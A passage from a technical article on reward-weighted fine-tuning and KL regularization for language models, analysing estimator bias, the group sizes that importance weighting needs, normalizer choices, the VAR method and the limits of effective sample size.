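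Both estimators equal the KL divergence on average, but their gradients may not equal its gradient on average. Changing the model changes both the estimate for a given response and the probability of sampling that response. Putting the estimate in the reward accounts only for the change in sampling probability, while putting it in the loss accounts only for the change in the estimate. For K1, the change in the estimate averages to zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. The other three combinations of estimator and placement give biased gradients.

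The table shows what each combination does to the running example at β = 0.2, treating each answer as a single token.

| Estimate and position | Average effect | Success rate at the optimum | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Penalizes KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | 0.887 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | 1 | Sometimes unstable |
| K3 in the loss | Penalizes KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | 0.812 | Stable |
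| K3 in the reward | Penalizes KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) and rewards KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | No optimum | Partial or complete collapse |

The last combination has no optimum because KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) grows without limit as the model abandons any response that π_ref can produce.

GRPO puts K3 in the loss, so it has a different target from J even with unlimited samples. Shah and colleagues compared this with putting K1 in the reward, which is unbiased, on two models trained on mathematics problems with β = 0.05. K1 in the reward scored higher on both models. Its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science for a Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for a Llama model. But on a code-reasoning task, training without any KL penalty worked best.

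When the responses come from the current model, GVPO's gradient equals the unbiased one up to a constant factor. When they come from an older model, all four combinations in the table are biased, but π* still minimizes GVPO's loss. Cao and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of updates on older responses, only two kinds can leave π* unchanged once training reaches it. One multiplies each response's update by an importance weight for the whole response, and the variance of those weights typically grows exponentially with length. The other puts the KL penalty in the reward and subtracts a baseline that equals β log Z(x) at the optimum. GVPO's group average is such a baseline, because under π* every response has the same penalized reward, β log Z(x).

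## How many responses a prompt needs

With self-normalized weights, unlike with GVPO, the target depends on N, so the case for weighted fine-tuning rests partly on whether it is practical to sample enough responses per prompt. The number needed ranges from a few to many millions. It depends mainly on how far π* is from π_ref, growing roughly exponentially with KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

### How one response comes to dominate

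Let w be the exact weight π*/π_ref, f a property of a response, and m the average of f under π*. For large N, the variance of the self-normalized estimate of m is about

(1/N) E_{π_ref}[ w² (f − m)² ].

*Large Language Bayes* (2025) uses this standard formula and adds a bound. If f never differs from m by more than δ, the variance is at most δ²(1 + χ²)/N, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π* from π_ref. Because the formula squares w, a response with ten times the weight of another can contribute a hundred times as much to the variance.

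In the running example (a 5% success rate and β = 0.2), the formula gives a variance of 0.213/N for the estimated success rate of π*. At N = 64, that is a standard deviation of 0.058, but the exact value is 0.179. The difference comes mostly from the 4% of groups with no correct answer, which give an estimate of zero and account for about four-fifths of the true variance. The formula is reliable only when a group almost always contains the responses that π* favors.

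Normally distributed rewards illustrate what happens before that point. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward under π_ref, divided by β. Each additional standard deviation of reward then multiplies the raw weight by e^s. In a typical group of 64, the best response scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the runner-up about 2.0. The best response has about a tenth of the group's total weight when s is 1 and about two-thirds when s is 4. This is weight degeneracy, in which one or a few samples carry almost all the weight.

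As a response's reward rises to z standard deviations above the mean, its frequency falls like exp(−z²/2) while its weight grows like exp(sz). The product of frequency and weight peaks at z = s, where π* is centered. The best of N responses reaches only about z = √(2 log N). If that is below s, the product is still rising at the edge of the sample, so the top response outweighs the far more numerous responses below it. The sample reaches the peak when N is about exp(s²/2). For normal rewards, KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is s²/2, so the threshold is exp(KL).

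### The exp(KL) threshold

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that this threshold holds generally, provided that log w is concentrated, meaning that its values under π* stay close to their average, KL(π* ‖ π_ref). They give one version for ordinary weights and a two-part version for self-normalized weights.

The first half says when a sample is large enough. Let N = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, and let

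ε = [ e^(−t/4) + 2 √P_{π*}( log w > KL + t/2 ) ]^(1/2).

For a property with values between −1 and 1, the estimate is then off by 2ε/(1 − ε) or more with probability at most 2ε. This bound is useful only when both terms in ε are small. The first is small only when t is large, and the second only when π* rarely produces responses with weights far above average.

The second half covers groups that are too small, with N = exp(KL − t) responses. Since w averages 1 over reference responses, at most a fraction 1/c of them can have a weight above c. The chance that any of the N responses has log w above KL − t/2 is therefore at most e^(−t/2). But if log w is concentrated, nearly everything π* produces is above that level. When the group contains no such responses, the estimate gives all the probability to lower-weight responses, which should have almost none.

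This second half applies directly to training because the soft best-of-N policy picks its response from the group, so it too produces those heavier responses with probability at most e^(−t/2). When N is far below exp(KL), weighted fine-tuning therefore trains toward a policy that almost never produces the responses typical of π*.

The theorem locates the threshold on a logarithmic scale and is not a practical guide to choosing N. Even with perfectly concentrated weights, its first half guarantees a failure probability below 10% only when N is more than 10^10 times exp(KL). Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best error bounds, and real estimates become accurate at much smaller N.

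### Why the variance criterion asks for more

The older approach requires a small mean squared error. Agapiou and colleagues prove that this error is at most 4ρ/N for a property between −1 and 1, where ρ = 1 + χ². This suggests N should be well above ρ.

ρ is never smaller than exp(KL), because ρ is the ordinary average of w under π* and exp(KL) is its geometric average. A few enormous weights can raise the ordinary average a great deal while hardly changing the geometric one. In the running example the two are close, with ρ at 15.7 and exp(KL) at 10.

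For normal rewards, the two response counts are exp(s²) and exp(s²/2), so the first is the square of the second. The extra responses are needed to sample an extreme tail. The average of w² under π_ref comes mostly from responses with rewards about 2s standard deviations above the π_ref mean, whereas rewards under π* are centered s standard deviations above it. When s is 4, only about three in 100,000 responses from π* have rewards more than 8 standard deviations above that mean.

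Sanz-Alonso proves that, with ordinary weights, a sample much smaller than χ² gives a bad estimate of either the total weight or the average of w under π* at least half the time. That average depends heavily on the extreme tail, so the result doesn't imply that estimates of bounded quantities, such as the success rate, would fail too.

The paper's own simulations show how hard that tail is to sample. For s = 3.5, Sanz-Alonso estimated χ² from 100 million draws and got a necessary sample size of about 10,000, but the exact value gives about 170,000. The estimate was too low because the draws that contribute most to χ² are 7 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 million draws is usually below 6.

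### The exact condition

Chatterjee and Diaconis left a gap around exp(KL), as wide as the typical fluctuations of log w. Beh, Flayac and colleagues closed it in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (November 2026). They consider a sequence of problems that may get steadily harder as N grows. For the normalizer, their theorem implies that the ratio of the group average of exp(r/β) to Z(x) converges to 1 if and only if w/N converges to zero for responses drawn from π*. N must therefore become much larger than the weight of nearly every response drawn from π*, with exceptions allowed only if their total probability under π* vanishes.

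Two consequences follow for exp(KL):

- If log N grows faster than KL, the estimate converges without any assumption about concentration.
- If log w has fluctuations of size L with no upper limit, N must be exp(KL + t), where t grows faster than L. A fixed multiple of exp(KL) is not enough.

The theorem concerns ordinary importance sampling, but comparing w with N also matters for self-normalized weights. The soft best-of-N policy can raise a response's probability at most N-fold, so any response with w above N gets less probability than it should.

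### Normally distributed rewards

For normal rewards, log w under π* has mean s²/2 and standard deviation s, so when N equals exp(KL), half of the responses from π* have a weight above N. The last column of the table gives the N at which only 2.3% do, where log N is two standard deviations above the mean.

| s | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² | N that exceeds 97.7% of the weights under π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 12 |
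| 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 400 |
| 3 | 90 | 8,100 | 36,000 |
| 4 | about 3,000 | about 9 million | about 9 million |

For very large s, the KL criterion is much more accurate than the variance criterion, because s²/2 + 2s is far below s². The two expressions are equal at s = 4, so the KL criterion has no advantage there yet. In the range that is practical for a developer, exp(KL) is best read as a minimum group size. Any smaller group is hopeless, and a group that reproduces π* closely has to be many times larger than exp(KL).

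The optimum raises the average reward by s standard deviations, so the table also shows how many responses a given improvement requires: few for one standard deviation, but many for three. If the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, β = 0.5 gives s = 2 and β = 0.1 gives s = 10. At s = 10, exp(KL) is about 5 × 10^21 and 1 + χ² is above 10^43. Both are far more responses than anyone could sample, so it makes no practical difference which criterion is right.

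### Rewards of 0 or 1

Aminian and colleagues show that 1 + χ² rises as β falls, but never above one divided by the reference probability of the best responses. For 0-or-1 rewards, that bound is 1/p, where p is the reference success rate. As β approaches zero, exp(KL) approaches the same bound, so the two criteria agree. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) also found that, for rare-event samplers, both criteria gave the same growth rates as the events became rarer.

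But at moderate β, exp(KL) can be badly misleading. The next table keeps β at 0.2 and includes the success rate of the soft best-of-N policy for groups of 16.

| Reference success rate | Success rate of π* | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² | w of a correct answer | Success rate with N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.993 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.992 |
| 5% | 0.887 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 0.518 |
| 1% | 0.600 | 8.1 | 36 | 60 | 0.135 |
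| 0.1% | 0.129 | 1.7 | 17 | 129 | 0.014 |

On the 5% prompt, a group of ten contains no correct answer 60% of the time, and the resulting target succeeds only 38% of the time. So even where exp(KL) is a fair guide, it gives only the size at which groups start to be useful.

On the 1% prompt, e^KL is about 8, which is too few responses. Eight responses include a correct one only 8% of the time, so the target can't succeed more often than that, while π* succeeds 60% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition fails here. Under π*, log w is 4.1 for the 60% of answers that are correct and −0.9 for the rest, and neither value is close to their average, the KL of 2.1. The weight of a correct answer, 60, is a better guide to how many responses the prompt needs, as the condition from Beh and colleagues would suggest.

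For the 0.1% prompt, π* stays close to π_ref, so exp(KL) is below 2 and no estimate of the success rate can be too low by more than 0.129. But a developer may care that the model trained with groups of 16 succeeds only a ninth as often as it should. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem, for ordinary weights, about estimating a small probability to within a given percentage. It replaces π* in the KL divergence with π* restricted to the event whose probability is being estimated. For the event that the answer is correct, the divergence is log(1/p), so the threshold is 1/p at every β. That is 20 responses for a 5% prompt, 100 for a 1% prompt and 1,000 for a 0.1% prompt.

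### Estimating Z is harder than sampling from π*

*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) shows that the number of responses needed also depends on what they are used for. It compares estimating Z to within a relative error of ε with producing a single response whose distribution is within ε of π* in total variation. Both tasks use only reference responses and their raw weights.

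If all weights have a fixed upper limit, the first task can take a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², while the second needs only about log(1/ε). Without such a limit, the number of samples for both tasks depends on how much of π*'s probability lies on heavily weighted responses. If only the KL divergence is known, estimating Z can take as many as exp(c·KL/ε)/ε samples, for some constant c. This is far more than the roughly exp(KL) samples that suffice when the concentration condition holds.

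The second task is the relevant one for training, because ordinary fine-tuning on responses from π* needs no estimate of Z. Soft best-of-N is one way to attempt it, but its error falls only like 1/N. Block and Shetty use a method called A* sampling, which has a simple version for a fixed group:

1. Give each response a random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Divide that number by the response's raw weight, exp(r/β).
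3. Keep the response with the smallest result and train on it alone.

The same steps with exponentially distributed random numbers are exactly soft best-of-N. Aminian and colleagues describe an equivalent form, which adds random noise to the rewards and keeps the response with the highest total. If the random numbers are uniformly distributed instead, the error falls exponentially with N. The total variation distance from π* is then at most (1 − 1/M)^N, where M is the largest exact weight.

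In the running example, M is 17.7. At N = 64, the success rate is therefore within 2.4 percentage points of its optimum, compared with a shortfall of 5.6 points for soft best-of-N. At N = 128, it is within 0.06 points, compared with a shortfall of 1.9 for soft best-of-N. Training on a single response per group makes each update noisier, but this noise averages out over many groups.

The improvement appears only once N is well above M, because better selection doesn't help when the good responses are missing.

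### The group sizes in use

The experiments on GVPO, SoftmaxGRPO, DRIFT and the mean-reward loss used between five and 16 responses per problem. With self-normalized weights, groups this small tightly limit how far the policy can move from π_ref. A policy that picks one of N reference responses has a KL divergence from π_ref of at most log N, which is 2.08 for groups of eight and 2.77 for groups of 16. The optimum in the running example has a divergence of 2.31, so groups of eight cannot reach it.

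For rewards without ties, Aminian and colleagues cite a tighter bound for ordinary best-of-N, log N − 1 + 1/N, which is 1.2 for groups of eight and 1.8 for groups of 16. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so training on groups of 16 cannot match the average reward of π* when s is above 1.77.

On verifiable tasks, the result depends largely on which prompts are in the training set. A group of 16 responses has at least a 90% chance of containing a correct answer only if the reference success rate is about 13% or more, and a group of eight needs a rate of about 25%. The case for weighted fine-tuning is therefore fairly strong for problems the model already solves sometimes. At a 50% success rate, groups of 16 come within 0.001 of the optimum, but at 1%, they train toward a policy that succeeds less than a quarter as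 often as π*.

Online reinforcement learning avoids the worst of this because it changes the policy in small steps. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the KL divergence between successive policies averaged less than 0.08, and exp(0.08) is only about 1.08. Splitting a large change into stages can also help weighted fine-tuning, but it raises the separate problem of which policy the stages end at.

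### Longer responses

A response's weight depends on its reward and not on its number of tokens, so length affects the group size a prompt needs only through how the reward changes as responses get longer. Long responses therefore don't necessarily need enormous groups, even though the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

The bad case is a reward that adds up over steps. Suppose a response has T independent steps, the reference policy gets each one right half the time, each correct step earns 1, and β is 1. The weight of the whole response is the product of the weights of its steps, so KL is 0.111 × T and 1 + χ² is 1.214 to the power T.

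| Steps | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 260 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 66,000 | 250 million |

Chatterjee and Diaconis work through the same kind of example and point out that KL grows in proportion to T, while the fluctuations of log w grow only like √T. The concentration condition therefore becomes easier to satisfy as responses get longer. This makes exp(KL) a more accurate guide to how many responses a prompt needs, but that number also becomes too large to sample in practice.

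Agapiou and colleagues stress that a large number of dimensions is not enough to cause this growth. It happens here because every step matters equally. If each step's reward were 0.9 times that of the step before, KL would stay below 0.66 at any length, and exp(KL) below 2. Dividing the total reward by T would also remove the problem, but only because π* would barely differ from π_ref. Lowering β in proportion to recover the improvement would also bring back the exponential growth.

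If the whole response instead gets a single reward between 0 and 1, and β is 0.2, no weight can exceed e^5, or about 148, however long the response is. Length then matters only if it changes the distribution of the reward. If a correct solution needs every step to be right, and the reference policy gets each step right 95% of the time, the success rate p is 60% for ten steps, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100, so 1/p is 1.7, 13 and 169. This growth is still exponential, but it comes from the difficulty of the problem, so a long answer to an easy question doesn't suffer from it.

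If the responses were sampled from a policy other than π_ref, each weight includes a correction with one factor per token, so response length again affects how many responses a prompt needs, even with a single reward.

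## Which samples share a normalizer, and who wrote them

The group size N affects the target only because each response helps set the denominator of its own weight. If the denominator doesn't depend on the response being weighted, the finite-group bias disappears, however noisy the denominator is. The denominator can still change how much each prompt counts in training. If another model generated the responses, the weights can also keep the trained model close to the wrong policy.

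### Leaving a response out of its own denominator

Suppose a developer divides each response's raw weight by the average raw weight of the other N − 1 responses in its group:

v_i = exp(r_i/β) / D_i, with D_i = Σ_{j≠i} exp(r_j/β) / (N − 1)

The responses are independent draws from π_ref, so D_i carries no information about y_i, and the expected loss splits into a product:

−E[ (1/N) Σ_i v_i log π_θ(y_i|x) ] = −E[1/D] · E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp(r(x,y)/β) log π_θ(y|x) ]

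The last average is Z(x) times the average of log π_θ under π*, so the loss equals

−c(x) E_{y∼π*}[ log π_θ(y|x) ], with c(x) = Z(x) E[1/D].

The factor c(x) is positive and doesn't depend on the model, so the minimizer is exactly π* for every group size of at least two.

The running example (a 5% success rate and β = 0.2) confirms this. Over all possible groups of eight, correct answers contribute 5.276 to the average weight per response and wrong answers contribute 0.675. The target's success rate is 5.276/5.951, or 0.887, the same as π*'s. Dividing by the whole group's sum instead gives a success rate of 0.323.

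The drawback of leaving each answer out of its own average is that weights can be much larger. A lone correct answer in a group of eight gets a weight of 148.4, because the other seven raw weights average 1. Its exact weight would be 17.7, and dividing by the whole group's average would give it only 7.6. If the group contains a second correct answer, each of the two gets a weight of 6.7. Groups with exactly one success therefore supply 98% of the weight on correct answers.

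On this prompt the extra noise is small, because exact weights also depend on rare successes. The noise is much larger on easier prompts. At a 50% success rate, 3% of groups have exactly one correct answer, but those groups supply a third of the weight on correct answers. The standard deviation of a group's total weight on correct answers is 1.7 times its mean, while with exact weights it is 0.35 times the mean.

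Prompts also no longer count equally. With groups of eight responses, c(x) is 6.0 for the running example, 1.8 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 1.05 for one with an 80% rate. The running example, the hardest of the three, therefore counts 5.7 times as much as the easiest. The imbalance shrinks as groups grow, and with 64 responses c(x) for the running example is 1.5.

A developer could also estimate the denominator, Z(x), from a second set of responses drawn only for that purpose, and the target would again be π*. Leaving one out gives the same target without the extra responses.

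### Leaving out the normalizer

A developer can also leave Z out of the loss, as Peng and colleagues do in advantage-weighted regression. Each prompt then keeps the same target, but its weight in the loss is proportional to Z(x).

With β at 0.2, Z(x) is 118.9 for a prompt with an 80% success rate and 8.37 for the running example, so the easy prompt outweighs the hard one about 14 to 1. Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026), in *FERPO*, a paper on robot control, work out when this matters. Without the normalizer, the loss is

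L(θ) = E_x[ Z(x) ℓ_θ(x) ],

where ℓ_θ(x) is the loss that prompt x would have with exact weights. The factor Z(x) wouldn't matter if the model could fit every prompt independently, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update for one prompt also affects the others. The direction of the combined update then depends on Z(x). If the network can't match every target exactly, so does the best compromise.

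Even a network that could eventually fit everything may not do so before training stops. At the start, the exactly weighted loss pushes up the log-odds of success 4.2 times as strongly on the running example as on the 80% prompt, because the running example is much further from its target. Without Z(x), the push is instead 3.4 times as strong on the 80% prompt as on the running example.

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards changes this emphasis but, as Sanokowski and colleagues point out, doesn't generally remove it. If the developer subtracts each prompt's mean reward, the factor becomes Z(x) exp(−r̄/β), which is 6.5 for the running example, 6.1 at a 50% success rate and 2.2 at 80%. The hard prompt then counts about three times as much as the easiest one. Only a baseline of β log Z(x) would make all prompts count equally, but it requires Z(x), which the method avoids computing.

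Equal emphasis can lower J. Suppose a model can't tell apart two users, one who wants an answer in English and one who wants it in French. The reference policy answers in English 95% of the time, and a reply in the right language has reward 1. With equal emphasis, the best forward-KL fit uses English 56% of the time. Without Z(x), the user who wants English counts 17 times as much as the other, and the best fit uses English 95% of the time, the same as the reference policy. The average reward is 0.5 whatever the model does, so moving away from the reference policy only adds a KL penalty. J is 0.37 with the normalizer and 0.5 without it.

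*AWAC* (2020), which develops a similar method for robots, gives the same argument that Z(s), the normalizer for state s, changes the weight of states but not of actions. In its experiments, leaving out Z(s) raised success rates on three robot-hand tasks, from 84% to 98% for turning a pen, from 0% to 95% for opening a door and from 0% to 54% for moving an object. This is a strong practical case for leaving the normalizer out, but it doesn't show that weighting states unequally helped. Z(s) has to be estimated when actions are continuous, and errors in those estimates may have caused the lower success rates.

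### One denominator for a whole batch

Some implementations could divide by the sum of the raw weights over a training batch that contains responses to several prompts. Each response then has less influence on its own denominator. In a large batch the denominator is almost constant, so dividing by it is close to leaving out Z(x).

Suppose a batch has eight responses to the running example and eight to each of seven prompts with an 80% success rate. The target's success rate on the hard prompt is 0.884, almost the same as for π*, but each easy prompt counts about 14 times as much as the hard one. If all eight prompts had a 5% success rate instead, the batch would behave like one group of 64, with a target success rate of 0.830. So sharing a denominator reduces the finite-group bias without extra sampling, but hard prompts count less whenever they share a batch with easy ones.

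The table compares the options for the running example with eight responses per prompt. The last column shows the weight of a prompt with an 80% success rate relative to that of the running example.

| Denominator | Target for each prompt | Success rate of target | Relative weight of the 80% prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Z(x) | π* | 0.887 | 1 |
| Sum over the group | π_N | 0.323 | 1 |
| Average of the other responses | π* | 0.887 | 0.18 |
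| None | π* | 0.887 | 14 |
| None, after subtracting the mean reward | π* | 0.887 | 0.33 |
| Sum over the batch described above | Close to π* | 0.884 | 14 |

Of the practical choices here, only the group sum weights prompts equally, and only it badly misses π*. If a model can fit all its prompts, uneven weighting is usually the smaller problem, because more training can overcome it but can't remove the group sum's bias.

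### Variational Alignment with Re-weighting

Variational Alignment with Re-weighting, or VAR, estimates the normalizer from a batch in a different way. Du and colleagues use the standard weights, exp(r/β)/Z(x), and their batch contains B prompts with one response each. To estimate Z for prompt x_i, they score every response in the batch as if it were an answer to that prompt:

Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x_i) exp(r(x_i,y_j)/β)

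This requires no new responses. They compute all B² rewards before training, and the only major addition to ordinary fine-tuning is a pass through the reference model to get its probabilities.

For their main comparison, they trained ten models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter common biases in reward models, such as a preference for long answers. They measured the average score that a reward model gave the models' answers on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the two models they also trained with GRPO. "SFT" means that ordinary supervised fine-tuning came first.

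| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| DPO | 63.2 | 58.4 |
| VAR | 67.2 | 61.5 |
| GRPO | 68.2 | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| SFT, then VAR | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | – | 60.3 |

VAR scored higher than DPO in 19 of 20 comparisons across the ten models, with and without prior fine-tuning. It was also faster than GRPO. One pass through the data took VAR 42 minutes on the Qwen model and 37 on the Llama model, while GRPO took 174 and 188. The Llama comparison probably understates what GRPO can do, because GRPO scored more than eight points below both DPO and VAR after fine-tuning.

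The same reward model supplied VAR's training weights and the test scores, which gives VAR an advantage over DPO. Win rates judged by GPT-4o also mostly favored VAR, so its lead isn't just an artifact of the scoring. The tables of rewards and benchmark scores don't include a model fine-tuned on the same data with equal weights, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the weights.

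### What the in-batch estimate measures

The factor π_ref in the formula for Ẑ would be correct, up to a constant, if the responses were drawn uniformly from all possible text. If they were drawn from π_ref(·|x_i), the factor shouldn't be there. The numerator of the weight has no such factor, so it is correct for draws from π_ref and the denominator is correct for uniform draws, but real responses to other prompts follow neither distribution.

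This matters because an answer to one prompt is usually a very improbable answer to another. If each token of a 100-token response is on average half as probable after the wrong prompt, the whole response is about 10^30 times less probable. An answer that ignores the question should also get a low reward. In that case only the prompt's own response contributes noticeably to its estimate:

Ẑ(x_i) ≈ (1/B) π_ref(y_i|x_i) exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β)

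Dividing exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β) by this leaves a weight of B/π_ref(y_i|x_i). The reward has cancelled, and the least probable responses get the largest weights.

An earlier version of the paper, *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), puts π_ref in the numerator as well. Each weight is then a fraction of the batch's sum, so it can't exceed 1. If the other responses contribute little to the sum, the weight is close to 1 whatever the reward, and the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning.

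A short answer to another prompt can be more probable than a long answer to the right prompt, and it would then dominate the estimate. The reward would no longer cancel, but the weight would depend mostly on which answer lengths happened to be in the same batch.

All of this is inferred from the published formulas, and the training code may work differently. It probably does, since weights of 10^30 and more would vary so much between examples that training could hardly be as smooth as the published curves. The code may, for example, average log-probabilities over tokens, which would make the responses far more comparable. The paper's appendices discuss clipping and negative weights but don't analyze the bias of Ẑ.

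### Why the ablation doesn't settle the matter

Du and colleagues compared their estimate with a more conventional one, which draws eight responses from π_ref for each prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning.

| Estimate of Z | Average score |
|---|---|
| In-batch, B = 2 | 67.49 |
| In-batch, B = 4 | 68.28 |
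| In-batch, B = 8 | 68.42 |
| Eight responses from π_ref per prompt | 68.32 |

They conclude that the in-batch estimate takes less compute and is more effective. The difference of 0.1 points is too small to support the claim that it is more effective, especially as the individual benchmarks moved in opposite directions. With the in-batch estimate, coding was 3.1 points higher and reasoning was 2.3 points lower.

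A more likely explanation is that the normalizer mattered little in this experiment because the training data had only one response per prompt. The data came from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt from various models, but Du and colleagues kept only the response with the highest GPT-4 ratings. No weight could then move probability from a worse response to a better one to the same prompt, so the choice of Ẑ only affected how much each prompt counted. They argue for exponential weights partly because rewards of 100 and 99 get weights that differ by a factor of e at β = 1, but this argument applies only when both responses answer the same prompt.

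Du and colleagues also show that the variance of Ẑ falls sharply as B goes from 2 to 8, and that it is lower than that of the estimate from fresh responses. Low variance doesn't imply low bias. In the running example, an estimate that always returned 1 would have no variance but would still be wrong by a factor of 8.4. The variance would also be low if Ẑ contains the probabilities of whole responses, because every estimate would then be tiny, and so would the differences between them. A better test would divide the average of Ẑ by an accurate estimate of Z(x) and check whether the result is the same for every prompt.

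### When another policy wrote the responses

A second problem with the UltraFeedback experiment is that other models wrote the responses, and no choice of denominator can fix this. Without a correction, the target is proportional to μ exp(r/β), where μ is the sampling policy, so training regularizes the model toward μ instead of π_ref.

Suppose a stronger model wrote the responses in the running example and succeeds 60% of the time. The target then succeeds 99.6% of the time, which may be what the developer wants. But it also copies the stronger model's wording. If that wording has a KL divergence of 10 from π_ref's wording, or 0.1 per token over 100 tokens, J is about −1.6, compared with 0.05 for the untrained reference policy. Training has therefore made the model much worse by the objective that justified the weights.

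Peng and colleagues designed advantage-weighted regression to penalize distance from μ, the policy that produced the data. In their experiments, μ is a mixture of past versions of the model. They store the latest 50,000 samples and train on all of them. Storing fewer made training unstable, and storing more slowed it down because the model stayed tied to older behavior for longer.

A developer who wants π* has to correct each weight for the difference between the two policies:

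w(y) = [ π_ref(y|x) / μ(y|x) ] · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Self-normalization works as before, with the product of the first ratio and exp(r/β) as the raw weight. Computing this weight requires the probability of every response under μ, which isn't available for text written by people or by many commercial models.

If μ is well chosen, the correction can make small groups far more effective. If the 60% model words its correct and wrong answers just as π_ref does, groups of eight of its responses with corrected weights have a target success rate of 0.869, compared with 0.323 when π_ref writes the responses. In a one-dimensional toy problem, Sanokowski and colleagues found that 1,024 samples from the current policy gave the right update direction 26% of the time, while samples from a policy twice as wide, with corrected weights, did so 99% of the time.

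Differences in wording quickly erase this advantage. If π_ref's wording also has a KL divergence of 10 from the stronger model's, the divergence of π* from μ is about 10.2, and the exp(KL) threshold is about 27,000 responses per prompt, compared with 10 when sampling from π_ref itself. A model that is much better at the task can therefore be a much worse source of samples for reaching π*.

If the developer draws half the responses from each policy, the sampling policy is the average of the two, and the ratio of π_ref to that average can't exceed 2. This mixture requires at most about twice as many responses as sampling from π_ref alone, and it can require far fewer when the stronger model's answers are also plausible under π_ref. The developer has to compute both models' probabilities for every response, including those sampled from π_ref.

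Another option is to accept a target between the two policies. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* derives a weighted fine-tuning loss from an objective that keeps the model close to both its initial version, π_0, and the current policy, π_t. With one KL penalty for each, and coefficients β_0 and β_t, the optimum is proportional to

π_0^α π_t^(1−α) exp( r/(β_0 + β_t) ), with α = β_0/(β_0 + β_t).

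If the developer samples the responses from π_t, the correction is (π_0/π_t)^α, which is less extreme than the full ratio. Suppose the log of the full ratio is normally distributed and the two policies have a KL divergence of 10. With equal coefficients, the correction's part of the divergence falls to 2.5, and the factor it contributes to the threshold falls from 22,000 to 12. However, the target is no longer π*. It depends on π_t, so it changes every time the developer samples again.

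## Whether effective sample size reveals a missed target

A developer training on a real prompt knows neither π* nor the reference success rate, so the shortfalls calculated so far are invisible during a run. Many practitioners look instead at the effective sample size, or ESS, which they can compute from the weights alone. With raw weights u_i = exp(r_i/β),

ESS = (Σ_i u_i)² / Σ_i u_i².

The effective sample size (ESS) is N if all N weights are equal and close to 1 if one response has nearly all the weight, so it detects weight degeneracy well. But a small group that contains no good responses also has equal weights, so ESS can be high whether the target has been reached or missed completely.

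### Where the formula comes from

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the effective sample size (ESS) to a 1992 report by Kong. Suppose we want the average of some property f under π*. N direct draws from π* would give an estimate with variance Var_{π*}(f)/N. In the original definition, the ESS is N times that variance, divided by the variance of the self-normalized estimate from N weighted draws. An ESS of 3 would mean that the weighted estimate has the same variance as an estimate from three direct draws.

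Nobody can compute either variance without knowing π*, so the usual formula relies on approximations. With w = π*/π_ref, the argument goes like this:

1. Ignore the bias of the self-normalized estimate and count only its variance.
2. Use the large-sample formula for that variance, E_{π*}[ w (f − m)² ] / N.
3. Assume that w and (f − m)² are uncorrelated under π*. The variance is then E_{π*}[w] · Var_{π*}(f) / N.
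4. Divide. Since E_{π*}[w] is 1 + χ², the ESS is N/(1 + χ²).
5. Estimate 1 + χ² from the group itself, which gives the formula in terms of the raw weights.

Step 3 removes f, which conveniently lets one number describe the whole group, but Elvira and colleagues regard this as a sign that the approximation must be loose. The same weighted group can estimate one property well and another very badly.

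### A perfect score for eight wrong answers

In the running example (a 5% success rate and β = 0.2), 1 + χ² is 15.7. The population value of ESS for a group of eight is therefore 8/15.7, or 0.51, which is 6% of N. The ESS formula can't return a value this low, because its minimum is 1.

The effective sample size (ESS) depends on how many correct answers the group contains. It is 1.10 with one correct answer and 2.08 with two. With none, which happens 66% of the time, all eight weights are equal and the ESS is exactly 8. The average over all groups is 5.7, or 72% of N.

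Everything in the example is known, so we can compare this with the original definition. One group's estimate of the success rate of π* has a mean squared error of 0.523, mostly because it is far too low on average. A single draw from π* has a mean squared error of 0.101. A group of eight is therefore equivalent to about a fifth of one direct draw, although the average ESS is almost six.

Larger groups make the target better and the score worse.

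| Group size N | Success rate of π_N | Average ESS | Average ESS/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.323 | 5.7 | 72% |
| 16 | 0.518 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 32 | 0.714 | 8.1 | 25% |
| 64 | 0.830 | 6.5 | 10% |
| 128 | 0.868 | 8.3 | 6.5% |
| Unlimited | 0.887 | – | 6.4% |

A developer who compared these group sizes by ESS/N would choose eight, the worst of them. The ESS itself is hardly a better guide, because it stays between 5.7 and 8.3 while the target's success rate rises from 0.323 to 0.868.

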